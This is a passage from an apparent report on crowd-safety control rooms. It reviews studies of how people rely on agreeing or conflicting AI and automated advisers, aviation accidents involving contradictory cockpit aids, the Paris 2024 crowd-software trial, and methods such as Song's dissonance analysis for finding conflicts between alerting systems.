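Other work suggests the problem isn't limited to speckled images. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* extended the comparison to people looking for knives in X-ray images of luggage, again with a 93% reliable aid. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people fell furthest short of the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when they had the most to gain from following it. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*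 (McCarley, 2020) reports that people paired with an aid were also substantially less efficient than pairs of people working together.

This is the reverse of automation bias and seems to conflict with Skitka's finding that students followed most of an aid's wrong instructions. The tasks may explain the difference. Skitka's students were busy tracking a symbol and had to look for contradictory evidence, whereas here the evidence filled the screen and people had nothing else to do. An operator with the passage on the main monitor might underuse both aids, and one busy on the radio might follow whichever aid sounds first.

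### A second opinion on an AI's advice

The experiments with AI advisers more closely resemble the conflict at the crowd desk, although their participants are less like trained operators. In *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), American crowd workers judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. An AI model advised them on 20 reviews and was correct on 15 of them. In the first experiment, some of the 428 participants also saw another worker's opinion, which agreed with the AI on 77%, 51% or 30% of reviews, depending on the group.

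Lu and colleagues distinguished over-reliance, which means following the AI when it is wrong, from under-reliance, which means rejecting it when it is right. They report differences between groups as Cohen's d, the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| How often the second opinion agreed with the AI | Fall in over-reliance (d) | Rise in under-reliance (d) |
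|---|---|---|
| 77% | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 51% | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| 30% | 0.44 | 0.22 |

These effects largely cancelled out, and accuracy did not change significantly. In the group with the most agreement, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about 6. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, this works out as

0.25 × 12 − 0.75 × 6 = −1.5 points of accuracy.

If the two effects stayed the same size, second opinions would help only when the AI was right less than about two-thirds of the time.

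Contradiction had a large effect on individual reviews. Based on the study's statistical model, a typical participant with no second opinion followed the AI about 87% of the time when it was right and 79% when it was wrong. When a worker who usually agreed with the AI contradicted it, those figures fell to 67% and 55%. People became more sceptical of the AI but hardly better at telling when it was wrong. Surprisingly, when the second opinion agreed with the AI, they followed the AI no more often than with no second opinion.

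A second experiment, with 516 participants, tested whether the source of the second opinion mattered. Some participants were told it came from another worker, and others that it came from a different AI model. The label made no significant difference. But the opinions labelled as AI were the same human judgements, so the experiment shows how people react to the label, not to the kinds of mistake a real second model would make.

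In the third experiment, the 336 participants could see a second opinion only if they asked for it, and most never did. In the group whose second opinions usually agreed with the AI, 31 people asked at least once. Lu and colleagues compared them with similar people who had no option to ask. Over-reliance was 47% among those who asked and 61% among the others, and under-reliance was not significantly higher among those who asked. This is the most encouraging result in the paper, but it comes from a small group who chose to ask. It also applies poorly to the crowd desk, where the second aid raises its alarm without being asked.

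A more basic weakness of all three experiments is that they may only show what people do with conflicting advice when they barely look at the evidence. Each review was 280 to 300 words, so the 20 reviews came to about 5,800 words. The median participant finished the whole first experiment in 176 seconds. Reading every review in that time would have required about 2,000 words a minute, so most people must have skimmed or relied on the labels.

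### Panels of three and five

*More Isn't Always Better*, published in March 2026, studied how Japanese crowd workers used advice from AI models. The main study had 260 participants, and a follow-up had 88 more. Participants read short profiles and predicted whether someone earned over $50,000, would reoffend within two years, or would want a second date. After giving an initial answer, they saw advice and explanations from one, three or five models, then gave a final answer. Each model was right on 35 of the 50 cases.

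When people's first answer differed from the majority of the models, they switched to the majority's answer this often:

| What the models advised | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| Three, all agreeing | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Three, split 2–1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Five, all agreeing | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Five, split 4–1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Five, split 3–2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

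When one of five models disagreed with the rest, switching fell significantly in the reoffending and dating tasks, but not in the income task. Confidence, measured on a scale from 0 to 6, rose by 0.4 to 0.5 points when three models agreed and fell by about 0.2 when they disagreed.

People had some reason to follow a unanimous panel. If the models' errors were independent, three models that are each 70% accurate would be right about 93% of the time when they all agreed, while the majority would be right only 70% of the time when they split. These models were trained on the same data, so the advantage was probably smaller. People also often followed a unanimous panel when it was wrong. On the income task, participants whose first answer was correct kept it only 21% of the time when all three models were wrong, compared with 60% when two of the three were wrong.

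The effect on accuracy was modest. With three models instead of one, average accuracy on income rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and median accuracy on dating rose from 64% to 68%. Accuracy on reoffending did not change significantly, and five models gave no further improvement.

A 2–1 panel and a 3–2 panel both have a majority of one, yet people's answers improved after they saw the first but not the second. Perhaps five explanations were too much to read. The study did not include a panel of two, which is the situation at the crowd desk. The follow-up gave three models human faces, names and a conversational style, but this did not significantly affect accuracy or how often people switched.

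### When visible disagreement changes nothing

In the studies of film reviews and AI panels, disagreement could reflect the difficulty of the case or the quality of the advice. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues removed one of these complications in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026). They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or too expensive. The participants had some experience of buying or assessing used cars, but none were dealers or appraisers.

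An AI model assessed each car from its photographs, from its written specifications, and from both together. Every participant judged 16 cars and saw the combined verdict on each, and half also saw the two separate verdicts. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Agreement was therefore no guide to whether the combined verdict was correct.

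| What people did | Separate verdicts hidden | Separate verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts agreed: followed correct advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Verdicts agreed: rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Verdicts disagreed: followed correct advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Verdicts disagreed: rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Seeing the separate verdicts agree made people more likely to accept the combined advice, whether it was right or wrong, but seeing them disagree made almost no difference. Across all the cars, showing the verdicts raised the odds of following correct advice by 28% and cut the odds of rejecting wrong advice by 25%.

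Written explanations were slightly more useful, raising the odds of a correct decision by 16%. But they mostly led people to accept the AI's advice, without helping them tell good advice from bad. Even the group that saw both explanations and separate verdicts was right only 66.9% of the time, when it would have been right 75% of the time by accepting every combined verdict. As with the speckled images, people did worse because they overruled an aid that was more accurate than they were.

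The fixed 75% is also the main limitation. The study shows that people find agreement reassuring even when they shouldn't, but not whether they would learn to use disagreement that did predict errors. They had no chance to learn, because nobody told them which answers were right. Mishra and colleagues also did not record whether people looked at the separate verdicts, so some may never have noticed the conflict.

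### Why do the results differ?

To compare the three studies of AI advice, it helps to start from what people did without seeing any agreement or disagreement.

| Study | Starting point | Effect of agreement | Effect of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | One AI, no second opinion | No increase in following the AI | Following fell by about 20 points when the AI was right and 24 when it was wrong |
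| *More Isn't Always Better* | One AI | Switching rose by 20 to 30 points with three models | Switching fell by 5 to 10 points with three models |
| Mishra and colleagues | Combined verdict only | Following rose by 9 points when the advice was right and 13 when it was wrong | No change |

The middle row is only a rough guide, because it compares different groups of people and different mixes of cases.

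Agreement raised reliance in two of the three studies. The film-review study may be the exception partly because its workers already followed the AI in roughly 80% to 90% of cases, which left more room for reliance to fall than to rise.

What the disagreement challenged probably matters more. In the film-review study, the second opinion contradicted the only recommendation on the screen. The car buyers saw a combined verdict based on both the photographs and the specifications. Since there were only two possible answers, the verdict always matched one of the two sources when they disagreed, and people could reasonably assume that the conflict had been resolved. The crowd desk has no combined verdict, so a lone movement alert might have an effect closer to that of the second opinion in the film-review study. If a supplier added a single overall risk score, operators might start to ignore conflicts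 between the signals it combined.

Some of the scrutiny attributed to disagreement may also reflect agreement making people less careful, and a study that compares only divided and unanimous panels can't separate the two effects. Car buyers who saw the separate verdicts rejected wrong advice 47% of the time when the verdicts disagreed and 25% when they agreed. Buyers who couldn't see the disagreement rejected wrong advice just as often in cases where the verdicts were divided, so the gap came mainly from agreement making people less careful.

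Even when disagreement did change behaviour, it mostly made people discount the advice in general, whereas careful scrutiny would lower reliance mainly when the advice was wrong. The film-review workers followed the AI less whether it was right or wrong, and people facing divided panels also switched less often to correct answers. The few workers who asked for a second opinion come closest to an exception.

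### Training, time and rare events

Most of these participants could take as long as they liked. Mishra and colleagues made people look at each car for at least 20 seconds. An operator who has several minutes to decide about the gate, with a radio going, may not compare the aids at all. In Kneeland and Houpt (2021), *Do people use all information when making decisions with an automated aid?*, people quickly judged the lengths of lines with help from an imperfect aid. They appeared to use only one source for each decision, either the aid or their own view of the lines. Rewards for good performance and early experience of the aid failing did not change this. An operator who worked the same way would not notice that the aids disagreed.

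Training could help or hurt. Experienced operators may know when each aid is unreliable, which crowd workers could not learn in a few minutes. But the airline pilots who did not follow TCAS commands were also experienced, and their confidence in their own judgement led to more near misses.

The experiments also made people choose between two answers and counted both kinds of error equally. A habit that lowers accuracy under those conditions, such as becoming suspicious whenever advisers disagree, could be sensible at the crowd desk if it leads to an easy check.

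Half the cars in the November 2026 study were overpriced, but danger in a crowd is rare, so two aids at the desk would agree mostly when neither raises an alert. If agreement reassures operators as it did the car buyers, it would also reassure them during the few intervals when both aids have missed a real danger.

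## What has happened in real operations?

Nobody in those experiments could get hurt if a participant trusted the wrong system. In aviation, people have died because crews trusted the wrong one, and cockpit recordings often let investigators establish to the second what each system was indicating to the crew. Records of crowd software are much less detailed and rarely show what one aid was doing when another raised an alert.

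### Überlingen: climb or descend?

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had been flying at 36,000 feet under the same air traffic controller in Zurich. The BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, reconstructed the collision in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

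TCAS first warns pilots with a traffic advisory and commands a climb or descent only if the danger persists. When both aircraft carry TCAS, as these did, the units coordinate so that one commands a climb and the other a descent.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS issues a traffic advisory in both cockpits |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
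| 36 | TCAS commands a climb in the Tupolev and a descent in the Boeing, and both aircraft start to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev crew |
| 22 | TCAS commands a faster descent in the Boeing |
| 13 | The Boeing crew report a TCAS descent, but the controller does not notice the message |
| 8 | TCAS commands a faster climb in the Tupolev, which is still descending |

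The Tupolev crew received the contradictory advice, unlike the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado. A copilot with no official duties on the flight pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot raised it again eight seconds before the collision, without effect.

Either plan would probably have worked if both crews had followed it. The Tupolev had descended to 34,890 feet when the aircraft collided, so a Boeing still at 36,000 feet would have passed about 1,100 feet above it. Even if the Tupolev had only stayed level, a Boeing descending at the rate TCAS first commanded would have passed roughly 700 feet below it. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller's plan while the other followed TCAS's. Two people in a control room could make the same mistake if each acted on a different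 aid.

TCAS can reverse its commands when a crew does the opposite of what it advises. But it could do so only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart vertically in the direction of the new commands, and these two were descending at almost the same altitude.

The crews' training had not prepared them for this conflict. The Boeing pilots had practised TCAS manoeuvres in a simulator, but never with a controller giving the opposite instruction. The Tupolev pilots had taken a course and practised aboard an aircraft on the ground, not in a simulator. Their manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS command, but it also described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions and listed the response to a climb command as a recommendation. Under European guidance from 1998, pilots were to follow TCAS if a controller contradicted it, but the guidance was not legally binding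 on either airline. BFU judged that neither the Tupolev operator's rules nor the international rules made clear what pilots should do in such a conflict.

The order of events probably mattered too. The Tupolev pilots had just started to descend when the TCAS command to climb came, and BFU assumes they would have followed TCAS if the controller had not already told them to descend. The instructor may also have trusted controllers more than TCAS, or not realised the other aircraft would receive the opposite command. The investigators could not tell which of these reasons applied.

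This conflict between a machine and a person was one of the two immediate causes the BFU identified. The other was that the controller noticed the danger too late. He should have given the instruction at least a minute earlier, and TCAS would then never have issued an advisory. He was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual collision warning on his radar. A controller in Karlsruhe received a collision warning just over two minutes before the crash and tried to phone Zurich, but couldn't get through.

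The BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization require pilots to follow TCAS commands whatever the controller says. It also recommended developing a way to send those commands automatically to controllers, who otherwise depend on a busy crew to report them by radio. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic management, held that TCAS commands take priority over nearly everything except dangers such as hitting terrain, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

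### Air France 447: a stall warning and a command to pitch up

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report* (2012), a set of slides from the French investigators, the BEA, describes how it began. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the measured speeds became temporarily inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with less protection. The pilots then made control inputs that destabilised the flight path, and did not connect the loss of airspeed information with the procedure for it.

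An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot needs to lower the nose to recover. The cockpit has a flight director, which displays bars showing the pilot how to steer. According to AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012), the pilot of AF447 kept pulling back on the stick, which caused the stall and prevented a recovery, and he may have been following the flight director.

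Of the three aviation cases, this is the clearest conflict between two machines, because the stall warning and the flight director called for opposite actions. It is less certain that the conflict explains what the pilot did, because the flight data recorder could not record the flight director's behaviour and investigators had to reconstruct it. Even a complete recording would not have shown whether he was looking at the flight director's bars.

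The Flight Safety Foundation gives two other explanations. The crew may have thought the stall warnings were false, or taken the shaking of the airframe as a sign that they were flying too fast. Both are compatible with a misleading flight director, since command bars that indicate a higher nose could make a stall warning easier to dismiss. The conflict may well have contributed, but the crew also faced icing and the loss of airspeed information, and did not carry out a checklist.

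The investigators made 41 recommendations. They recommended that Europe's aviation regulator have Airbus review the flight director and possibly change it to switch off in a stall or display appropriate commands, according to Agarwal, who writes the blog Bangalore Aviation. Either change would remove the contradiction before it reached the pilot.

### The 737 MAX: several alerts from one bad sensor

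A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both accidents, a faulty sensor set off the captain's stall warning and made his speed and altitude readings wrong. It also activated MCAS, software that lowered the nose when the angle between wing and airflow seemed too steep.

The US safety board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (NTSB, 2019) describes how MCAS worked. When a pilot was flying manually with the wing flaps retracted, a high reading from either of the two angle sensors made MCAS move the horizontal tail to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse this movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the high reading continued, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. On the Lion Air flight it did so more than 20 times in about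 six minutes.

The captain's stall warning, his low airspeed reading and MCAS all pointed towards lowering the nose, but all three depended on the same faulty sensor, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. Alerts also warned the crews that the speeds and altitudes displayed on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. The Lion Air first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed, presumably to check the readings. The altitude may not have been an independent check, since controllers' radar normally displays the figure sent by the aircraft's own transponder.

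In these cases, the captain's instruments disagreed with the first officer's, but the more dangerous conflict was between the pilots, who were trying to raise the nose, and MCAS, which kept lowering it.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise unwanted nose-down movement and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the electric trim. To assess the hazard, it had pilots fly a simulator in which the stabiliser moved as MCAS would move it. But Boeing did not simulate the sensor fault, so the tests had no stall warning and no alerts that speed or altitude readings disagreed. Boeing rated the hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

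The sensor fault had also occurred on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, with a different crew. That captain switched off the electric trim, switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. The crew worked through three checklists and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew seem to have used the same switches, but their aircraft was still badly out of trim and they had to keep pulling back to hold it level. From the recorded data, the electric trim appears to have been working again about half a minute before impact. MCAS soon pushed the nose down again.

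The NTSB concluded that several alerts at once can increase workload, and that the combination of alerts did not prompt the accident crews to start the right procedure immediately. It did not measure how much the alerts contributed to the crashes. Its report used preliminary information and, according to NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt, did not analyse the pilots' actions. The earlier Lion Air crew landed despite the same main alerts, so the alerts alone can't explain the crashes. The false reading and the repeated nose-down commands were more basic causes.

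The US regulator issued an emergency airworthiness directive after the first crash and an emergency order of prohibition after the second (FAA, 2022). Boeing developed an MCAS software update that added layers of protection. According to Aerospace America, the safety board made seven recommendations, which included testing how pilots respond to all the alerts that a fault could produce. A crowd-safety supplier that tests its movement alert without the density display beside it leaves out the same kind of information as Boeing did.

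### Crowd software at the Paris Games

The most detailed figures on crowd software come from the French trial around the 2024 Olympics and Paralympics. The organisations using the software supplied the figures to the independent Comité d'évaluation, and each had devised its own indicators, so the committee advised caution in interpreting the figures.

| Type of detection | User and period | Alerts | False alerts |
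|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd density | Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 42 (10%) |
| Crowd density | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 41 (12%) |
| Crowd density | SNCF, Olympics | 5 | 0 |
| Walking or driving the wrong way | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 0 |
| Crowd movement | Paris police, Paralympics | 2 | 0 |
| Entry into a closed area | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 324 (21%) |
| Abandoned objects | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 151 (78%) |
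| Abandoned objects | SNCF, Olympics | 270 | 168 (62%) |
| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 7 | 3 (43%) |

The Comité d'évaluation rated detection of crowd density, intrusion and wrong-way movement broadly satisfactory. It found the results uncertain for crowd movement, uneven for abandoned objects, and very unsatisfactory for fires and falls. In Cannes, where the city tested different software, the fall detector mistook the pavement for a person lying on the ground.

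Density detection did well in the table, but an alert counted as correct if the event the software was looking for was really there, whether or not the alert was useful. RATP considered only one of its 346 density alerts operationally relevant. Users often set a high threshold to avoid disturbing staff. One setting required more than 10 people at a density above 5 per square metre, well over the 2 per square metre that Dutch events informally use. The software sometimes had trouble counting people in tightly packed crowds, where an accurate count matters most.

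The movement results are even harder to interpret. RATP set the required speed so high that it received no crowd-movement alerts during the Olympics, though it had received one earlier, at a Taylor Swift concert. SNCF reported only two detections and pointed out that the software could mistake a group calmly walking in the same direction for a sudden crowd movement. Wrong-way detection was much more sensitive. Committee members visiting an Olympic site saw that a single step in the wrong direction could set it off.

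These percentages are shares of alerts, not of uneventful intervals, so they cannot be used as false alarm rates in Bayes' rule. The hit rates are also missing.

Technicians had calibrated the system in fine weather, and heavy rain at the start of the Olympics impaired some types of detection, so staff temporarily switched off certain cameras. At the Cannes film festival, the city's software produced 37,194 alarms. Staff processed 25,639 of them, and none of those required anyone to go to the scene.

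The users' own assessments were more favourable. Paris police reported that 55 of their alerts during the Paralympics had prompted the command room to act. But the Comité d'évaluation listed only one police intervention, for an intrusion, that would not have happened without the software. Five of SNCF's six video operators wanted the trials to continue, while one Paris police officer told the committee that the software was perhaps the future, but not the present.

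The committee attributed the small number of interventions partly to the exceptional police presence, since officers on the spot would usually have noticed a dangerous crowd anyway. An understaffed event might therefore benefit more from the software. The French Senate later judged the results too limited to justify either adopting the software permanently or abandoning it, although all the users had praised it. According to Dumortier (2026), in *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO*, the committee and members of parliament concluded that the software made no significant contribution to security at the Games.

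### The Kumbh Mela and newer deployments

India's 2025 Kumbh Mela in Prayagraj also used cameras with AI crowd monitoring. On 29 January 2025, a crush killed at least 30 people there, officials said. These facts don't show whether the software failed. It may have missed the danger, had no view of the right place, or raised an alert that nobody could act on in time. To find out which happened, an investigator would need the software's output from the minutes before the crush and a record of what the operators did.

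The plans for the 2027 events at Nashik and the Magh Mela describe what police and organisers intend the software to do. A camera count or a list of functions can show that a control room will have several aids, but not how accurate they are or how often they disagree. The French trial was small and flawed as a test of the software, but it produced numbers that outsiders could question.

### Has a density aid contradicted a movement aid?

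None of these accounts describes a density predictor and an anomaly detector contradicting each other in a real control room. This is only weak evidence that such contradictions don't happen, because the French figures are separate counts for each type of alert and don't show which alerts occurred together.

The totals suggest that one-sided alerts were common. During the Paralympics, Paris police received 401 density alerts but only 23 for crowd movement or wrong-way movement. Unless a few movement alerts each coincided with many density alerts, most of the density alerts must have come alone. During the Olympics, RATP received 346 density alerts and no crowd-movement alerts.

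These could be hundreds of conflicts or none. The movement function may not have been running on the same camera, and at RATP its threshold was so high that the absence of an alert meant very little. The concert passage describes the opposite combination, a movement alert with no density alert. Some of the 23 police alerts may have been of this kind, but it is impossible to tell how many from the totals.

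To document such a conflict, a control room would have to record the quiet aid as carefully as the one that raised the alert. For the passage at minute six, the record might look like this:

| What to record | Entry for the passage | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Each aid's output and threshold, on a shared clock | Forecast of 1.8 people per square metre for ten minutes ahead, threshold 2; movement score 5, threshold 3 | The aid that raised no alert leaves no trace |
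| Coverage and working condition | Both aids running, both covering the whole passage | A camera pointing elsewhere looks like a sign of safety, as it could have at the Gare de Lyon |
| Software version and settings | Version and settings in use that evening | Nobody can tell whether a high threshold explains the silence |
| What the operator saw and did | Movement alert opened after 20 seconds, steward sent after 40 | Investigators have to guess, as with the Air France flight director |
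| What happened next | Actual density and movement over the following ten minutes | Nobody can tell whether either aid was right |

The forecast needs to stay in the record after newer ones replace it. Otherwise an investigator might find only the later density, which could have passed 2 people per square metre, and conclude that the two aids had agreed.

Aviation investigators asked for similar improvements after Überlingen. The BFU recommended recording conversations and background noise at controllers' workstations, and storing enough data to replay exactly what was on a controller's screen. Fire and impact had destroyed the Boeing's TCAS computer, but investigators could still recover some of the Boeing's data, including the command to descend, because the Tupolev's unit had stored it. Two crowd aids could keep a similar record of each other's outputs, even if they came from different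 suppliers.

Official reports can also omit the role of software. During the French trial, a software alert led an SNCF operator to spot a trespasser in a railway tunnel, and security staff issued a formal report. According to the Comité d'évaluation, the report named the operator who had seen the offence but did not mention the algorithm. The omission made sense legally because a person had confirmed what was on the camera, but someone searching such reports for cases involving AI would not find this one.

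Some missing information is easy to collect. At Vaires-sur-Marne, an Olympic site east of Paris, the software detected two police patrols entering a monitored area. Police did not check whether it had missed any others until the committee asked, and then confirmed that only those two patrols had been there that day. Missed crowd movements are harder to find because nobody keeps a list of them, so any sample of footage would have to include periods when neither aid raised an alert.

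Control rooms would also need to record conflicts that ended well. Accident reports mostly cover cases that went badly wrong, so they can't show how often operators handle the same contradiction safely. The earlier Lion Air flight is a rare exception, and it probably became well known only because the same aircraft crashed on its next flight.

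## How can conflicts be found before and during use?

If a control room logs the recommendations of both aids, its staff can document a conflict after it happens. A conflict is easier to fix if it is found earlier, while the suppliers can still change the settings. When the aids' rules are known, an engineer can do much of this early checking on paper.

### Song's method

*Modeling, analyzing, and mitigating dissonance between alerting systems*, Song's 2002 doctoral thesis, presents one systematic approach to finding conflicts. The first step is to describe the situation with a single set of variables, a state space, that determines the outputs of both aids.

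Let N be the number of people in the concert passage and v the velocity of the most unusual group towards the square. The passage has recently gained six people a minute, so the density predictor's ten-minute forecast is (N + 60) / 200. The predictor raises an alert when this forecast is above 2. The anomaly detector raises an alert when v is more than three standard deviations from normal, that is, when |v − 1.2| / 0.3 > 3.

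The next step is to derive the conditions under which the two rules conflict. The density alert requires N > 340. The movement alert requires v below 0.3 metres per second or above 2.1. That leaves two regions of conflict:

- Movement alert only: N is 340 or less, and v is below 0.3 or above 2.1.
- Density alert only: N is above 340, and v is between 0.3 and 2.1.

A passage with 300 people inside and a cluster drifting back at 0.3 metres per second is in the movement-only region. A passage where some teenagers are running towards the stage at 2.5 metres per second is in the same region. An engineer can find that ambiguity without watching any footage.

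These conditions assume perfect measurements. Song's third step estimates how likely sensor error is to cause a conflict, and how much it contributes compared with the difference in logic. Suppose the errors are independent, with standard deviations of 0.1 people per square metre for the forecast and 1 for the movement score. The table divides an invented six-hour evening into three situations.

| True situation | Minutes | Expected minutes of conflict | With both errors halved |
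|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet: forecast 1.2, movement score 1 | 300 | 7 | 0 |
| Just below both limits: forecast 1.9, score 2.5 | 40 | 15 | 7 |
| Cluster walking back: forecast 1.8, score 5 | 20 | 19 | 20 |

Sensor error causes about 22 of the 41 minutes of conflict. Better cameras would remove roughly two-thirds of those 22 but would slightly lengthen the conflict in the last row, because noise sometimes hides it.

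None of this shows which conflicts are dangerous. To find those, Song and Kuchar (2003), in *Dissonance between multiple alerting systems. II. Avoidance and mitigation*, model alerting over time as a hybrid process, in which some quantities change continuously while alert levels jump. They then use backward reachability analysis, which starts from the disaster and works back to every state that can lead to it. The states in this set where the alerting systems conflict form the "dangerous dissonance space".

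In the passage, let disaster mean 800 people, or 4 per square metre. Something blocks part of the exit, and the passage starts to gain g people a minute. Redirecting arrivals at the station takes five minutes to stop the growth, so the operator has to start before the number inside reaches

800 − 5g.

People near the obstruction turn back at once, which sets off the movement alert. Suppose the predictor needs several minutes of footage to detect the new trend, so its alert comes only when N passes 340. An operator who waits for the aids to agree acts only then. If the passage gains 80 people a minute, it peaks at 740. If it gains 100 a minute, it peaks at 840, and the operator needed to act by the time it held 300 people. Waiting for agreement is dangerous whenever the passage gains more than 92 people a minute.

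Song and Kuchar propose changing either the alert thresholds or the way people control the process. Lowering the density threshold to 1.8 would trigger the alert earlier, at 300 people, which is just in time if the crowd grows by 100 people a minute, but it would also cause more false alarms. Alternatively, guards could walk to the fences on any movement alert, before anyone decides to close them. The aids would disagree as often as before, but fewer of their conflicts could end in disaster. If the head start cut the response from five minutes to three, waiting for agreement would be safe up to about 153 people a minute.

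### Two aircraft examples

Song demonstrated the method on a conceptual case of in-trail spacing, where one aircraft follows another, and tried several remedies on it. Such a conflict can arise if, for example, one aid alerts when the aircraft are less than 3 nautical miles apart and another alerts when they are less than two minutes from collision. Two aircraft 2.5 miles apart at the same speed would set off only the distance alert, while two aircraft 6 miles apart and closing at 4 miles a minute would set off only the time alert.

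The other example paired TCAS with Airborne Conflict Management (ACM), a proposed system that would have to work alongside it. *Initial efforts toward identifying aviation alerting system dissonance* (Song and Kuchar, 2003) showed that in some geometries, a pilot's response to an ACM alert could cause TCAS to issue an undesirable advisory. Song's thesis identifies conditions that ACM's manoeuvres must meet to avoid this.

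The same thing could happen at the concert. If an operator holds the gate because of a density alert, the people behind it stop moving, which sets off the movement detector too. The operator might take the second alert as confirmation that holding the gate was right, even though holding the gate caused it.

Both of Song's examples come from the design stage, one conceptual and one with a proposed system. They show that the analysis can be done, but not how many real conflicts it would have prevented. The analysis also needs rules that someone can write down. A detector trained on footage may have no simple boundary like v < 0.3, and its supplier may not reveal how it works. In that case, control room staff have to find the boundary by testing.

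### Replaying old footage and inventing new cases

Some of the analysis can start before there is software to test. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose drawing a diagram of what the person and the machine each do, and marking every point where one passes something to the other. For each point, analysts ask how the output could fail, for example by being inaccurate or by changing a lot after a small change in the input. They then trace the causes and consequences through the diagram.

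The paper's worked example is a fictional air traffic control aid that recommends a landing order. Its listed failures include a recommendation that keeps changing and one that takes the controller too long to understand. After enough of these failures, the controller may ignore the aid altogether or follow it without understanding it. The paper illustrates the approach but doesn't test whether it finds more problems than other methods. It also considers only one aid, so a crowd-safety team would have to add the points where an operator compares two aids.

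Once both aids exist, the obvious test is to run them on the same recorded footage, with the settings they will have during the event. This gives a good estimate of how often they disagree. At the illustrative error rates used earlier for Bayes' rule, the aids would disagree in about 104 ten-minute intervals over 20 six-hour evenings. But only about five of those intervals would involve real danger, and the movement detector would be the aid that warned in only one of those five.

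Recordings have another weakness, which the ACM example brings out. They show what the crowd did after the decision someone made that night, and can't show what would have followed a different one. For that, a team needs a simulation or a staged exercise. Useful cases for the passage include these:

- A surge packs people into the last 4 metres before the gate while the average density stays at 1.2.
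- Rain smears a lens that both aids depend on, so the count falls while the tracking becomes erratic.
- The operator holds the gate after a density alert, and the standstill sets off the movement detector.
- A dense group walks from an area that one aid covers into an area that only the other covers, and the displayed threat drops although the group hasn't changed.

The last case adapts a warning from Kuchar, who considered it inappropriate for one system to raise an alert shortly before handing over to another that no longer classifies the hazard as a threat. For every case, the team should write down in advance what a good response would be. Otherwise they may be tempted to call whatever the operator did reasonable.

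### Testing people with good and bad advice

A replay shows what appears on the screens, but not how the operator interprets it. The best recent example of testing people and an aid together is a June 2025 study of nurses by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods at Ohio State University.

*How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State University, 2025) describes a study in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten patient cases and rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. Participants did well if they rated their concern high for patients heading for an emergency and low for the others. Every case included a display of vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details.

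*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers' own account, reports that the study used historical intensive care cases. Participants worked under four conditions: without AI, with a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, with AI annotations highlighting relevant data, and with both.

| AI predictions | Performance compared with no AI |
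|---|---|
| Most correct | 53% to 67% better |
| Most misleading | 96% to 120% worse |

The fall can exceed 100% because the researchers measured how well people's concern separated emergencies from other cases. Suppose nurses without AI rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients. A fall of 100% would close that three-point gap, and a fall of 120% would leave them slightly more concerned about the other patients than about the emergencies.

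The algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses handled easily on their own. But the nurses consistently got those cases wrong when they saw a misleading prediction, so they did not make up for the algorithm's weaknesses. Adding annotations made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. Rayo said the prediction, displayed as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

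That detail is relevant to the crowd desk because it suggests that showing contradictory evidence on the screen may achieve little if something more prominent is beside it. But the prediction and the annotations in the study were parts of the same early-warning tool, so nobody had to choose between two tools' assessments of a patient. The results also compare the best and worst predictions, so they don't show the average effect of using the tool in a hospital.

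Researchers recommend an approach they call Joint Activity Testing, which involves testing people together with the AI and looking separately at cases where the AI does well, struggles and fails, because an average can hide a rare disaster. They also warn against relying on patches for each failure a test reveals, since no test finds every failure and a patch can introduce new faults.

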